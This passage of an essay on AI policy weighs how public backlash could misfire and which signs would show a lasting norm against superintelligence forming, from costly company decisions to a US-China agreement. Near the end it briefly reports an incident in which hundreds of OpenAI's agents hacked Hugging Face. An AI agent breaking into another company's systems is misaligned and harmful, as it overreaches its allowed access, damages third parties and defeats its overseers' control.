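Finally, public anger can produce a rule against the wrong thing. The Chernobyl disaster was an argument for better reactors, but AI Impacts notes that much of the public took it as an argument against nuclear power. AI Impacts blames the resulting restrictions for large costs and thousands of deaths a year in some countries, partly from air pollution by coal power stations. Someone who puts more weight on accidents or nuclear waste would judge the restrictions less harshly. Alcohol prohibition is another warning,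 since it enriched gangsters and didn't end drinking.

A similar mistake is quite possible with AI. Most of the triggers that Miller expects to cause a backlash, such as unemployment and pornography, involve systems that pose little risk of catastrophe. Legislators could respond by banning chatbots that flirt while leaving the training of stronger models alone. Campaigners can guard against this by saying exactly what they want to forbid. *Keep the Future Human* separates the development that governments should prohibit, chiefly runaway progress to superintelligence, from the much larger share that they should only manage. The draft superintelligence treaty would likewise permit some AI work under international supervision. Once the public is angry, though, the people who wrote these careful proposals may not control what legislators pass.

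### Signs to watch

Evidence should change the estimate only if its likelihood depends on whether the norm will succeed. Suppose the current estimate is a 10% chance of success, and some event has a 60% chance of happening within two years if a lasting norm will form but only a 20% chance if it won't. The estimate should rise to 25% if the event happens in that time and fall to about 5% if it doesn't.

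By this test, more signatures and more worried poll respondents are weak evidence, because both would be likely even if the norm were going to fail. Costly decisions are much stronger evidence. Transformer, the news site that published Bengio's appeal, approved when OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 in September, but objected that a company should not be the one to decide. Such a decision would be good evidence of a norm if the company gave up revenue because of a danger and did not soon release something equally risky. If companies keep praising restraint while releasing stronger models on schedule, the estimate should fall.

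Excuses are also informative. A company can now announce that it is building superintelligence and expect investment. If executives began to deny that aim, or to explain why their project should be an exception, they would be treating it as something that needs defending. Denials could also mean that the work had only become secret, so observers should check them against purchases of chips and electricity. Recruitment is another useful measure, particularly whether frontier companies have to pay new researchers much more than other technology companies pay for similar skills.

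In Washington, the content and sponsors of bills will matter more than their number. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions recent legislative efforts to suspend AI progress until federal oversight exists. A vote that divided both parties would be a better sign than a larger vote along party lines. The best sign from governments would be an American and Chinese agreement to limit development, with a way to check compliance, even if the limits were initially too loose to slow anyone down. An agreement covering only the use of AI, such as keeping it out of nuclear launch decisions, would be welcome but should raise the estimate much less.

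The response to accidents may be the most revealing. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of risky medical trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. AI has now had its own incident. Benton recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If, by the end of 2027, governments have passed no binding limits on development and the incident has dropped out of public debate, campaigners should expect less from the next one.
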